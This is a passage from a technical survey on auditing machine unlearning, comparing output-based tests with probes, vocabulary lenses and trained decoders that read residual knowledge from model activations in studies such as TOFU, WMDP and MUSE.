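Ruling out wrong options can raise a multiple-choice score well above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that never recognizes the right option but can always rule out one wrong option scores 33% on average, and one that can always rule out two scores 50%. Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions before any unlearning was between these, at 42.9%. Unlearning may lower such a score by removing general knowledge that helps rule options out, and without a retain-only model the auditor can't tell how high a score elimination alone would produce. Harder wrong answers reduce the problem. Gekhman and colleagues drew wrong answers from 1,000 samples of the model's own answers, because randomly chosen wrong answers are often too easy to dismiss.

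The third objection is that an interface may return only text, whereas Li and colleagues assume an attacker who receives both tokens and logits. An outside auditor then has to sample, and can use bounds like those of Scholten and colleagues. A defender of the behavioral view could also ask why a difference between 0.004 and 0.001 should matter if no user can see it. One answer is that users can see it if they ask often enough, and the probability indicates how often that is. Another is that interfaces change, and anyone who obtains the weights can compute the probabilities.

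Most researchers classify this criterion as behavioral. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge measured by token probabilities "external", and Lee and colleagues class answer probability and truth ratio as output-level metrics. Maini and colleagues' use of it is closer to a middle position between behavioral and representational, since they value probability for revealing knowledge that doesn't show in the written answer. The behavioral label fits wherever users can see probabilities or sample many times, because the model itself produces the preference and the auditor has trained nothing to find it. For a chatbot that returns one short reply, the criterion is closer to the middle. It also measures only what reaches the output. In ordinary models that had not undergone unlearning, Gekhman and colleagues found that a linear probe ranked answers better than any of the probability scores they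 tried.

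## The case for judging by linear probes on activations

A developer who accepts a deletion request promises to remove something from the model. On the representational view, written answers and answer probabilities can't confirm the removal, because a model may compute the right answer in its middle layers and suppress it in the last few. Anyone who holds the weights can stop the computation at any layer and read the activations there. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych require that after ideal unlearning, nobody can extract any information about the forget set from the model. They compare behavioral audits to penetration testing, where testers attack running software from outside, and probe audits to inspecting the source code, which gives stronger guarantees.

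The argument is easiest to accept for a model with published weights, because an attacker can then see the activations as well as the text. Users of a chatbot behind a company's interface never see the activations, so the argument there has to rest on the promise itself or on the worry that hidden information will come back. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that minimal fine-tuning restored the original behavior of models that had appeared to forget, and concludes that unlearning had suppressed the information without erasing it. Goel and colleagues hold that European data-protection law requires full removal, a legal claim that experiments on activations can't settle.

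### Fitting and testing a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an unlearned model still encodes Carmen Montenegro's genre. The auditor must train the probe on other authors. If the training data included Montenegro, the probe could learn her genre from the label, and its success would not be evidence that the model retained it. In TOFU's forget10 setting, the auditor can train the probe on the 180 retained authors and test it on the 20 forgotten ones.

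For each training author, the auditor writes the question followed by the right answer, and then the same question followed by a wrong one. The auditor runs both texts through the model and copies the activation vector at the last token after layer $\ell$. Call this vector $h_\ell(q,a)$. The probe turns it into a probability that answer $a$ is right:

$$p_\ell(q,a) = \sigma\left(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell(q,a) + b_\ell\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

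Here $\sigma$ squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1. With $y_i = 1$ for a right answer and $y_i = 0$ for a wrong one, the auditor chooses the weights $w_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$ to minimise the prediction loss over the training examples:

$$-\sum_i \left[y_i \log p_\ell(q_i,a_i) + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-p_\ell(q_i,a_i)\right)\right].$$

This is ordinary logistic regression with many parameters to fit. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the vector has 4,096 entries, and a probe trained on fewer examples than that can usually label them all correctly even if the labels are random. So only the probe's performance on facts that weren't in its training data counts.

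The auditor then scores each candidate genre for Montenegro, checks whether historical fiction comes first, and does the same for the rest of the forget set. Information may be readable at one layer but not another, so the auditor repeats this at every layer. Picking the best of 32 layers by test score would let chance inflate the result, so the auditor should choose the layer using a separate set of development questions.

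The last step is to fit and test the same kind of probe on the retain-only model. If, hypothetically, the probe ranks the right genre first for 45% of forgotten authors in the unlearned model and for 30% in the retain-only model, the 15-point difference is the evidence that the knowledge is decodable. Measuring how much of a probe's success comes from its own training requires separate control experiments.

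Auditors can vary both the label a probe predicts and the method used to read it from the activations. Reisizadeh and colleagues prefer a trained decoder that writes free text, but they note that RMU's developers had already attached a linear probe to the middle layers and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

### Answers that a probe ranks first and the model never writes

Gekhman and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the three criteria. They put about 1,700 questions each to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. To make the answers hard to guess, they asked whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book.

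For each question, the candidates were the model's greedy answer, 1,000 sampled answers, and the correct answer if the model had never produced it. Every scoring method ranked the same candidates and was measured by $K$ from the probability criterion, the share of right-wrong pairs it ordered correctly. Three "external" scores used only token probabilities: the answer's total probability, its length-normalised version, and the probability of the word "True" when the model is prompted to judge whether the answer is correct. The "internal" score was a linear probe's output. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as a case where an internal score has a higher $K$ than every external one by a statistically significant margin.

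They fitted the probe on 2,000 other questions that each model had answered correctly, pairing the model's own right answer with one of its wrong ones. They reasoned that a probe can learn to recognise correct answers only if the model's activations distinguish them from wrong ones. They also removed overlaps between the training and test questions, including cases where a person in a training question was the spouse in a test answer.

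The probe had a higher $K$ than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than the best external score's in relative terms (0.70 rather than 0.50, for example), but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the "True" score, so the models could often verify an answer that they were unlikely to write.

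One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It gave almost none to the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", and never wrote it in 1,000 samples, though it did write "Volvo", which also counted as correct. Total probability ranked the right answer above the wrong one in three of the eight right-wrong pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. But the probe scored "Volvo Buses" at only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate. The example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the question contains the word "Volvo", and a readout that merely favored names matching the question would do well on it.

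For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list of candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of the questions. The figure falls to 7.2% if the model must also give the correct answer a probability below 1%. A generation test would detect no knowledge in these cases, even with many samples per question.

But about three quarters of the probe's improvement over greedy decoding depended on the researchers adding correct answers that the models had not produced. Greedy decoding was 21.2% accurate. Using the probe to choose among the models' own answers raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding the missing correct answers raised it to 32.0%. Having to supply the correct answer is a small obstacle for an attacker who wants an author's genre and can list every genre, but a large one for an attacker who wants a laboratory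 protocol.

None of the three models had undergone unlearning, so unlearning didn't cause the gap between the probe and the probability scores. An auditor who finds the same gap in an unlearned model can't attribute it to the unlearning without checking how large it was in the original model.

### Probing a model that had unlearned Harry Potter

Lynch and colleagues probed a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on text with generic terms in place of those specific to the books. GPT-4 graded how much recognisable Harry Potter content the model added when it completed passages, and the score was 77% lower than before fine-tuning.

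Lynch and colleagues fitted one probe per layer at the last token, using 1,239 trivia questions with two options each. On questions with easy wrong options, probes identified the correct answer as accurately in the unlearned model as in the original, and more accurately than the original model answered. On hard questions, where the wrong options were more plausible and closer to the world of the books, probes did somewhat worse on the unlearned model. They also used a method that finds, without labels, a direction in the activations along which contradictory answers get opposite scores. They needed labels only to decide which end of that direction meant "correct". On easy questions, this method gave similar results for the two models, though it was less stable across layers in the unlearned one. On hard questions, its accuracy barely matched that of the models' own answers.

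The easy questions are weak evidence, because a model can rule out a wrong option that has little to do with Harry Potter without knowing the answer. The hard questions test the facts more directly, and the unlearning seems to have removed a little of the knowledge they test. The comparison didn't include a model that had never been trained on the books, so the score a probe would reach without the knowledge is unknown. An auditor also learns less from the probes than the contrast with the 77% drop suggests. The unlearned model answered the two-option questions nearly as well as the original, and did better on short-answer questions, so a better generation test was enough to show that the unlearning had failed.

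### Hiding a class by changing the last layer

Image classifiers show how a network can stop giving an answer but keep the features that supported it. The network turns an image $x$ into a vector of features $\phi(x)$, and a final linear layer uses them to compute one score per class, $W\phi(x)+b$. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made networks forget whole classes, such as all airplanes. They then discarded the final layer, froze the rest, and fitted a new linear layer on images from every class, including the forgotten ones.

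The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class after networks unlearned one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

| Network | Its own output | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% |
| Retain-only | 0.00% | 77.35% |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 92.57% |
| Random-label | 0.00% | 92.49% |
| UNSIR | 0.48% | 85.29% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 74.79% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00% | 67.09% |
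| SVD | 0.00% | 61.80% |

Random-label unlearning, which retrains the network on the forgotten images with arbitrary labels, cut the network's accuracy on them from 94% to zero within the first few steps, but probe accuracy hardly changed. If we compared this probe accuracy only with the original network's, nearly all the knowledge would seem to have survived.

A probe on the retain-only network's features still reached 77.35%, even though that network had never seen the forgotten class. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the transferability of learned features. A network that can distinguish nine kinds of object computes features that help a probe recognize a tenth, once the probe has labeled examples of it. Only the 15 points above that baseline are therefore evidence that random-label unlearning left something behind. SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD fall below the baseline, so this test detects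 no residual information for them. In four of the other five settings, which used different datasets or numbers of classes, all six methods exceeded the retain-only network. In the fifth, where the networks forgot one class out of a hundred, none did. Most settings therefore provide good evidence of residual information, but much less of it than the raw probe scores suggest.

In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on a baseline, Gao and colleagues applied the same unlearning methods to the final layer alone, leaving every feature unchanged. With random labels, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class again fell to zero, and accuracy on the other nine was 93.39%, slightly better than the 92.93% from changing the whole network. An auditor who looked only at outputs would have rated this procedure as highly as changing the whole network, even though it removed nothing from the features.

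They also derive how the final layer can do this. In a classifier at the end of training, the features of each class $k$ tend to cluster around their mean $\mu_k$, the means spread out evenly, and the final layer's weight vector $w_k$ points in the same direction as $\mu_k$. If the means stay fixed and the engineer applies a NegGrad objective, which raises the loss on the forgotten class, the best weights for that class are

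$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

The weight vector for class $k$ now points directly away from the images it used to match, so every other class fits them better and the network never predicts class $k$. The images still form a tight cluster at $\mu_k$, so a new probe can identify them. Measurements on trained networks agreed with this account, and only the forgotten class's weights moved out of alignment with its mean.

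*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) finds a similar effect in a small artificial network. Training the network on its other outputs was enough to weaken the target output, but stronger probes still found traces of the target. The study cautions that unlearning in language models may not work this way. One reason is that a language model's final matrix has a row for each token, not for each fact. Reversing the row for "historical" would suppress the word in every answer, so a method that hides only Montenegro's genre has to make changes that depend on the question. The probes' tasks also differ, because Gao and colleagues' probe was trained on labeled pictures of the forgotten class, whereas a probe that an auditor tests on held-out facts is not trained on labels for those facts.

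To fix this, Gao and colleagues tie the final weights to the class means during unlearning, so that the network can't forget a class just by changing the direction of one weight vector. Combined with UNSIR, this reduced probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31.16%. They count a score far below the retain-only network's 77.35% as a success, but if the retain-only network is the standard, such a score indicates over-unlearning, this time in the features.

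### Residual information in bits

Goel and colleagues measure how much the original and unlearned models' activations have in common. They give each text a label $Y$, which is 1 if the text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't. The mutual information $I(Y;B)$ is the number of bits that the original model's activations $B$ reveal about this label, and $I(Y;U)$ is the same quantity for the unlearned model's activations $U$. A method called partial information decomposition splits each of them into a unique part and a shared part:

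$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\text{unique}} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I^{U}_{\text{unique}} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

$I^{B}_{\text{unique}}$ is called unlearned knowledge, because only the original model has it, and $I_{\text{shared}}$ is called residual knowledge. Estimating $I_{\text{shared}}$ involves fitting one logistic probe to each model's final layer while encouraging the two probes to make the same predictions. The estimate is the label's entropy (its uncertainty in bits) minus the average loss of the best pair of probes that agree.

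After gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 0.41 bits of residual information about TOFU. NPO left 0.26 bits and RMU 0.08, while a model retrained without the forget set had 0.002. Gemma and Qwen models gave similar values. If half the texts come from the forget set, a yes-or-no classifier with the same error rate on both halves needs an accuracy of about 86% to carry 0.41 bits, 67% for 0.08 and 53% for 0.002. Forget quality was 0.55 for the Llama model after gradient ascent and 0.72 after RMU, so both would have passed that test at its usual threshold.

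At least some of the values must be inaccurate, though the order of the methods may still be right. By the first equation, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total for every method applied to one original model, but for Llama the total ranges from 0.63 bits with gradient ascent to 0.89 with RMU. Goel and colleagues also describe their estimate of shared information as a lower bound, and argue that a high value is therefore a definite warning. For the same reason, a low value such as RMU's 0.08 bits doesn't show that little information remains.

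Agreement between the probes is also a loose requirement, because they can make the same predictions from different features. If unlearning left an unusual mark on the activations for forget-set texts, a probe could identify the texts by that mark and agree with the original model's probe. The measure would then count damage from unlearning as surviving knowledge.

### What the label allows an auditor to conclude

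Goel and colleagues' probes predict whether a text was in the forget set, not what the text says. For a question about the writing style of Xin Lee Williams, one of TOFU's invented authors, the probes gave a 92% probability that the question belonged to the forget set on the original model and 85% on the unlearned model. The result bears on whether a trace of the deleted data remains, which may matter to someone who asked for deletion, but a model could keep such a trace after losing every fact in the data.

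It isn't obvious what the trace consists of. The comparison texts appear to be questions about retained authors, and the original model trained on those authors too. Its activations couldn't indicate which authors would later be deleted, so a probe on that model presumably has to recognise the authors themselves. The two groups ought to be easy to separate in the retrained model as well, since it receives the same names and has learned about only one group. Goel and colleagues take the retrained model's near-zero score as validation of their measure, but that score is hard to explain if the probe recognises authors.

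Probe accuracy is even weaker evidence when the label can be read off the prompt. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), which studies a behavior instead of facts, presents the same items to two reasoning models under two contrasting conditions. It reports that probes distinguished the conditions with an accuracy of 0.99 before unlearning and 0.93 to 0.99 after. But any model that processes the prompt will carry information about the condition. The more relevant label was whether the original model would give in on a particular item. Probes could barely predict that (an AUC of at most 0.68 for one model and 0.58 for the other, where 0.5 is chance), and the paper concludes that these activations can't settle whether a precursor of the behavior survives.

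For facts, the most useful label is whether a candidate answer is right, tested on facts that the probe hasn't seen. Gekhman and colleagues used this label on models that had not undergone unlearning, and Lynch and colleagues used it on an unlearned model without a retain-only reference. *Suppression is not Deletion* uses a related label, whether code usage is deprecated or current, in language models that write code. Developers may want a model to stop suggesting functions that a software library has retired, and the study applied four unlearning recipes for this to models with about 7 billion parameters. After each one, linear probes could distinguish deprecated from current usage about as well as in the original model. If the probes were tested on functions from their own training examples, they could simply have learned from the labels which ones were deprecated. Success on functions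 they had never seen would be much better evidence that the model still held the information.

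## Other ways of reading activations, and why they disagree

Besides using a linear probe, an auditor can get an answer from activations by projecting them onto the model's vocabulary or by training a new output layer that generates text. These methods can give different answers for the same activations, so calling knowledge "decodable" means little unless the auditor names the method.

Readouts differ in how much training they need. The logit lens needs none, and the Jacobian lens needs only ordinary text. A linear probe needs labeled facts, and the decoder that Reisizadeh and colleagues train needs answers from the forget set. More training helps a readout pick up information that a simpler one misses, but also makes it more likely to learn answers that aren't in the model.

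### Reading a middle layer through the vocabulary

The logit lens applies the model's final matrix, $W_U$, to an earlier layer. The auditor takes the activation $h_\ell$ after some middle layer $\ell$, multiplies it by this matrix and converts the resulting token scores to probabilities:

$$D^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell).$$

To test for Carmen Montenegro's genre, the auditor would check whether "historical" ranks near the top of the lens's list at any layer. The lens isn't fitted to labeled examples, so the answer can't have come from the auditor's labels.

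But the logit lens assumes that middle layers store information in the same coordinates as the last layer. Suppose layer 12 stores "historical" along one direction, and later layers rotate it into the direction that $W_U$ maps to that word. The logit lens would miss the information at layer 12 even though it is there. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measure, Don't Optimize* that unlearning can change the geometry of the activations without removing what they encode, which makes the assumption even riskier.

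They use the Jacobian lens instead, which Gurnee and colleagues described in July 2026. It first estimates what the later layers would do to the vector. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, in which each entry gives the change in one number of a later vector when one number of an earlier vector rises slightly. To build the lens, the auditor runs the model on generic text, computes the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ at position $i$ to a later target layer $m$ at the same or a later position $j$, and averages the results:

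$$J_\ell = \text{average over texts and positions of }\ \frac{\partial h_{m,j}}{\partial h_{\ell,i}} \quad (j \ge i).$$

The auditor then multiplies an activation by this average, applies the rescaling that the model normally uses before its output, and multiplies by $W_U$:

$$z_{\ell,i} = W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_{\ell,i}).$$

The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. In the example, $J_\ell$ would include the rotation, so it would move "historical" to a direction that $W_U$ can decode. If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this method would be the same as the logit lens, apart from the rescaling.

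The average describes what later layers usually do to a vector, but they may do something else when the question is about Montenegro. If an unlearned model suppresses her genre only in questions about her, an average over generic text would barely reflect the suppression, and the lens could show an answer that later layers remove. That is useful in an audit, but it also means a high-ranking token may not be one the model was about to write. Song and colleagues note that the earlier experiments validated the lens on general text, not on models trained to suppress an association.

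### How many guesses the auditor may make

A lens returns a ranked list of tokens, so someone has to decide how far down the list an answer still counts. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, proposed an early rule for this. Extraction succeeds if the right answer is anywhere in a set of $B$ candidates. Their first method takes the $k$ most probable tokens under the logit lens from each layer in a chosen set $L$, which gives a budget of

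$$B = k|L|.$$

Taking four tokens from each of five layers gives a budget of 20. The second method selects the tokens whose probability rises or falls most between one layer and the next, because a deleted answer often became likely in the middle layers and then disappeared by the last one.

Patil and colleagues give three reasons for allowing several guesses. An attacker may be able to check each candidate, as when guessing a password. An attacker may also act on all of them at once, such as by harassing someone at every possible email address. And the owner of the data may reasonably object if a method reliably puts their real address in a list of 20.

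They tested the rule on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using facts it already answered correctly in one token. They deleted each fact with ROME, which edits one weight matrix, by making the model answer "dummy" instead. The second method recovered the deleted answer 18% of the time with one guess and about 38% with 20. More guesses helped little, which suggests that many of the remaining answers were far from the top of the lists.

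A 38% recovery rate means more when the answers are hard to guess. Twenty random guesses at a ten-digit phone number would include the right one about twice in a billion tries, so recovering 38% of phone numbers would be a severe leak. But a list of 20 common literary genres would probably include historical fiction without any help from a model. As with leak@k, the auditor should report the retain-only score for the same number of guesses, or at least how often the 20 most common answers to that type of question include the right one. The 18% from a single guess is harder to attribute to luck.

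The rule for building the list matters as well as its length. Patil and colleagues trained one defense to keep the deleted answer out of the top tokens at selected layers. With ROME, this defense cut the success rate of their first method from 37% to 4%, but their second method still succeeded 20% of the time on the same edited models. A stronger defense, which made the lens probabilities as even as possible, brought both methods down to about 2%. But when the researchers reworded the questions and sampled the model's written answers, they still recovered 28% of the facts. An auditor who relied on the lens alone would have passed models that could still write the answer, because a lens reading covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

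### A direction that the final layer ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue mathematically that a model's activations can still encode a fact even when its output reveals nothing about it. Their argument relies on the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

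Suppose a model's last activation has just two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and its vocabulary has three tokens with scores $x+2y$, $2y$ and $-x+2y$. Changing $y$ moves all three scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change the tokens' probabilities. The model could set $y=1$ for authors of historical fiction and $y=-1$ for authors of romance, and with $x=1$ the three tokens would have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% in both cases. The genre could then be read from $y$ but not from the output.

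In the general version, $R$ is the last activation, $W$ is the final matrix, and $v$ is a direction of length 1. The quantity

$$\Delta(v) = \inf_{\lambda}\left\|Wv - \lambda\mathbf{1}\right\|_\infty$$

measures how unevenly a step along $v$ changes the scores. Here $Wv$ lists the change in each score, $\lambda\mathbf{1}$ is an equal change to all of them, and $\Delta(v)$ is the largest difference left after choosing the best $\lambda$. If $\Delta(v)\le\varepsilon$, the direction is $\varepsilon$-insensitive. In the small example, $\varepsilon=0$ for the direction of $y$.

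Let $S$ be the sensitive content, $C$ the question plus any tokens already written, and $Z$ the next token. The activation's average position along $v$ for content $S$ is $\mu_S$, and normally distributed noise with variance $\tau^2$ surrounds that average. If this noise and the rest of the activation are independent of $S$ and $C$, then

$$I(S;R) \ge \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S).$$

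The entropy power $N(\mu_S)$ grows as $\mu_S$ becomes more spread out. The first bound sets a minimum on the information the activation carries about $S$, whatever the final matrix is. The second implies that the output's information about $S$ shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. So changing only the final matrix could remove nearly all information about $S$ from the output while leaving the activations as informative as before.

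The two bounds measure slightly different things, because only the second conditions on the question. If a question has one right answer, the question determines $S$, so $I(S;Z\mid C)$ is zero for any model, even one that always writes the answer. The conclusion still holds, because under the same assumptions, if $\varepsilon=0$ the next token is independent of $S$ even without conditioning on the question, as in the small example.

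The theorem shows that a model could hide a fact this way. Reisizadeh and colleagues go further and attribute the success of current unlearning methods mainly to insensitivity in the final layer, but they didn't measure $\Delta(v)$ in any unlearned model. A real vocabulary matrix has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so a direction with $\varepsilon$ exactly zero would be a coincidence unless training created it. The theorem also covers only the activation just before the final matrix. If a readout recovers an answer from a middle layer, later layers may have erased that answer before it reached the final matrix.

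### A decoder trained on the forget set

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for hidden answers in real models by training a new output matrix for each layer of each unlearned model. They started each matrix as a copy of the model's own output matrix, then trained it to predict the next token of the correct answer from that layer's activations for the question and the answer so far. They used 80% of the forget-set questions for training, then used each matrix to generate answers to the other 20%.

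This decoder is also linear, since it consists of one matrix multiplication followed by softmax, but it is much larger than an ordinary linear probe. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and activations of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 131 million weights, compared with about 16,000 for a probe that chooses among four labels. The auditor also uses the decoder to generate text one token at a time. The language model processes each new token before the decoder predicts the next, so the model's general language ability can contribute to the decoder's output.

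On TOFU, they tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after NPO, after SimNPO (a simpler variant of NPO) and after RMU. By the entailment grader's scores, almost all the unlearned models leaked more through the decoder at some layers than in their own answers. Their own answers scored 18.6% after NPO, 15.6% after SimNPO and 17.4% after RMU, against 26.7% for the original model. The retain-only model of the same size in *Leak@k* scored 16.9% on single samples. The unlearned models' written answers were therefore close to what a model without the knowledge would produce, but the decoder results suggest that more knowledge remained than those answers showed.

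The MUSE test used news articles and Llama-2-7B. The decoder continued articles from the forget set more faithfully than the unlearned models did, and it answered more questions about them in the final layers. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the models' own word-for-word leakage as near zero for every method. NPO's ROUGE score of 0.3 out of 100 fits that description, but GradDiff's 22.5 and SimNPO's 13.9 do not. An ordinary generation test would have shown that unlearning was incomplete for those two methods.

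One MUSE question is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. After NPO, the model answered 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave 2005. The decoder was also right for two other methods whose models gave wrong years. But the couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported, so a model that had never seen the news article could have worked out the year, and so could a decoder using that model's activations.

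For WMDP, the researchers made the biology questions open-ended and had a language model grade the answers. After unlearning with GradDiff, NPO or SimNPO, Zephyr-7B leaked almost nothing in its written answers, but the decoder recovered substantial content from its activations. RMU did worse than NPO and SimNPO under the decoder, although it had looked better on multiple choice because its accuracy was lower (31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO and 41.6% for SimNPO).

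None of these tests includes a decoder trained on a retain-only model, although such models exist for TOFU and MUSE. They use the original model and the unlearned model's own output as reference points instead. The omission matters more than it would for a probe tested on unfamiliar authors, because Reisizadeh and colleagues describe a split by question, not by author. If the split was random, the decoder was trained on the answers to about 16 of a typical TOFU author's 20 questions and then tested on the other four.

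### Four verdicts on RMU

Readouts disagree most sharply about RMU. Li and colleagues trained a four-way linear probe at every layer on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel and colleagues also found less residual information after RMU than after any other method they tested. The trained decoder and the Jacobian lens instead suggest that more of the information remains. Song and colleagues' Jacobian lens score, J-Access, had a median of 0.88 across the RMU models they audited.

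| Study | What the readout looks for | Readout | Finding for RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Letter of the right option | Linear probe at each layer | Slightly above chance (25%) |
| Goel and colleagues | Whether a text is in the forget set | Two linear probes made to agree, final layer | 0.07 to 0.09 bits, against 0.002 to 0.003 after retraining |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | Text of the answer | Trained output matrix at each layer | Substantial leakage on WMDP |
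| Song and colleagues | Name of a forgotten author | Jacobian lens, top 10 tokens | Median 0.88, where 0 is retain-only and 1 is original |

Much of the conflict arises because the methods test for different things. A model's activations can stop showing that a text belongs to the forget set and still encode an author's name. To pick the right letter on WMDP, the model has to process and compare four options, and damage to that comparison could make a probe fail even if some of the model's knowledge of biology survived. The J-Access score uses questions that point to a forgotten author without naming them, and counts a hit if a piece of the name appears among the top tokens. It measures whether the model still connects the question with the author, not whether it knows the author's genre.

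The scales differ too. J-Access measures how far the unlearned model's rate of names found by the lens lies from the retain-only model's rate toward the original's. If the lens found names for 20% of questions in the retain-only model, 30% in the original and 28.8% in the unlearned model, the score would be 0.88, although the lens found names for only 28.8% of questions in the unlearned model. Goel and colleagues report 0.08 bits for Llama, which is low for an unlearning method but 40 times the value for a retrained model. They also trained ordinary membership probes on every layer, and report that forget-set information was still linearly decodable across the unlearning algorithms they tested. So even when the target is the same, the estimate from the final layer can make a model look more thoroughly unlearned than separate probes do.

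Differences between readouts matter especially for RMU because of how it works. On text to be forgotten, it trains the activations $M(t)$ at one layer towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled up by a constant $c$, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\left\|M(t)-c\,u\right\|^2\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. If this loss reached zero, every token of every hazardous text would have the same activation at that layer, and no readout there could tell one answer from another. In practice some variation remains around the large shared vector. A lens that isn't fitted to the unlearned model may pick up mostly the shared vector, whereas a trained readout can learn to subtract it and use what is left. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the Alignment Forum, reports that clearing this "junk" from the activations restored a significant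 part of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it.

Li and colleagues' version of RMU updates only three neighboring layers. Activations before those layers are identical to the original model's, so any readout there gives the same result before and after unlearning. A probe's failure at these earlier layers is therefore not evidence that RMU removed anything, nor is a decoder's success evidence that a better method would have removed more from them.

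The models also varied. Song and colleagues audited publicly released models trained on TOFU with many settings, so their median includes weak attempts at unlearning. Among the RMU configurations they examined more closely, one group scored 0.05 and another 0.59. The RMU model that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested on TOFU may have been one of the weak ones. With 64 samples per question, its written answers had a leakage score of 96.7%, higher than the original model's 84.3%. Either the unlearning had failed or the grader was passing wrong answers, so a high decoder score on that model would be a poor guide to RMU in general.

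Weak unlearning is a less likely explanation on WMDP. Li and colleagues and Reisizadeh and colleagues both used Zephyr-7B, and both report 31.2% multiple-choice accuracy in biology for the RMU version, so they may have tested the same model. If so, the gap between the linear probe and the decoder more likely comes from the task, the size of the readout, or what the decoder learned from its training answers. An auditor could narrow down the cause by having the decoder score WMDP's four options instead of writing text, which would give an accuracy directly comparable with the linear probe's.

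## Whether a probe finds the knowledge or supplies it

A probe trained on correct answers may store some of them itself. If it then produces "historical fiction" from an unlearned model's activations, the genre might have come from the model, the probe's training, or clues in the question. This ambiguity is the main objection to probes. Vocabulary lenses avoid the problem of training on the answers, but clues in the question can still help them.

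If an auditor splits TOFU's questions at random instead of by author, a probe can learn Carmen Montenegro's genre from some of her questions and repeat it on the others. The probe only needs activations that indicate which author a question is about, and any model that can tell names apart has those, even one never trained on TOFU.

Clues can make a probe's results misleading even when the probe has never seen the author. A name may suggest a country, and a question that mentions an author's novels about medieval queens reveals the genre. A retain-only model would also pick up these clues.

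### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied whether activations encode grammar, such as a word's part of speech. A probe can do well at this by memorizing that "walk" is usually a verb, so they gave it a second task that it could only memorize. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the two steps. The researcher assigns a random label to every word in the vocabulary, then relabels the whole text to match, so that "walk" might be an adverb wherever it appears. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

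$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. The networks did better on a harder task, predicting grammatical links between words. Redesigning the networks could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, often didn't help.

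Low selectivity can partly reflect the activations rather than the probe, because activations that identify each word clearly make its random label easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a readout that prompts the language model itself. It reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it the least selective readout in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other experiments. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language, since "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb, and the best strategy is pure memorization.

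A control task's usefulness in an unlearning audit depends on how the auditor splits the data into training and test sets. If the split is by question, the auditor can assign each author a random genre, keep it the same across that author's questions, and train a second probe to predict it. Suppose this probe predicts the random genres with 70% accuracy on the test questions. An accuracy of 75% on the real genres would then be weak evidence that the model still holds the knowledge. If the split is by author, the probe has seen none of the test authors and can't predict their random genres better than chance. Selectivity then adds nothing to a comparison with chance.

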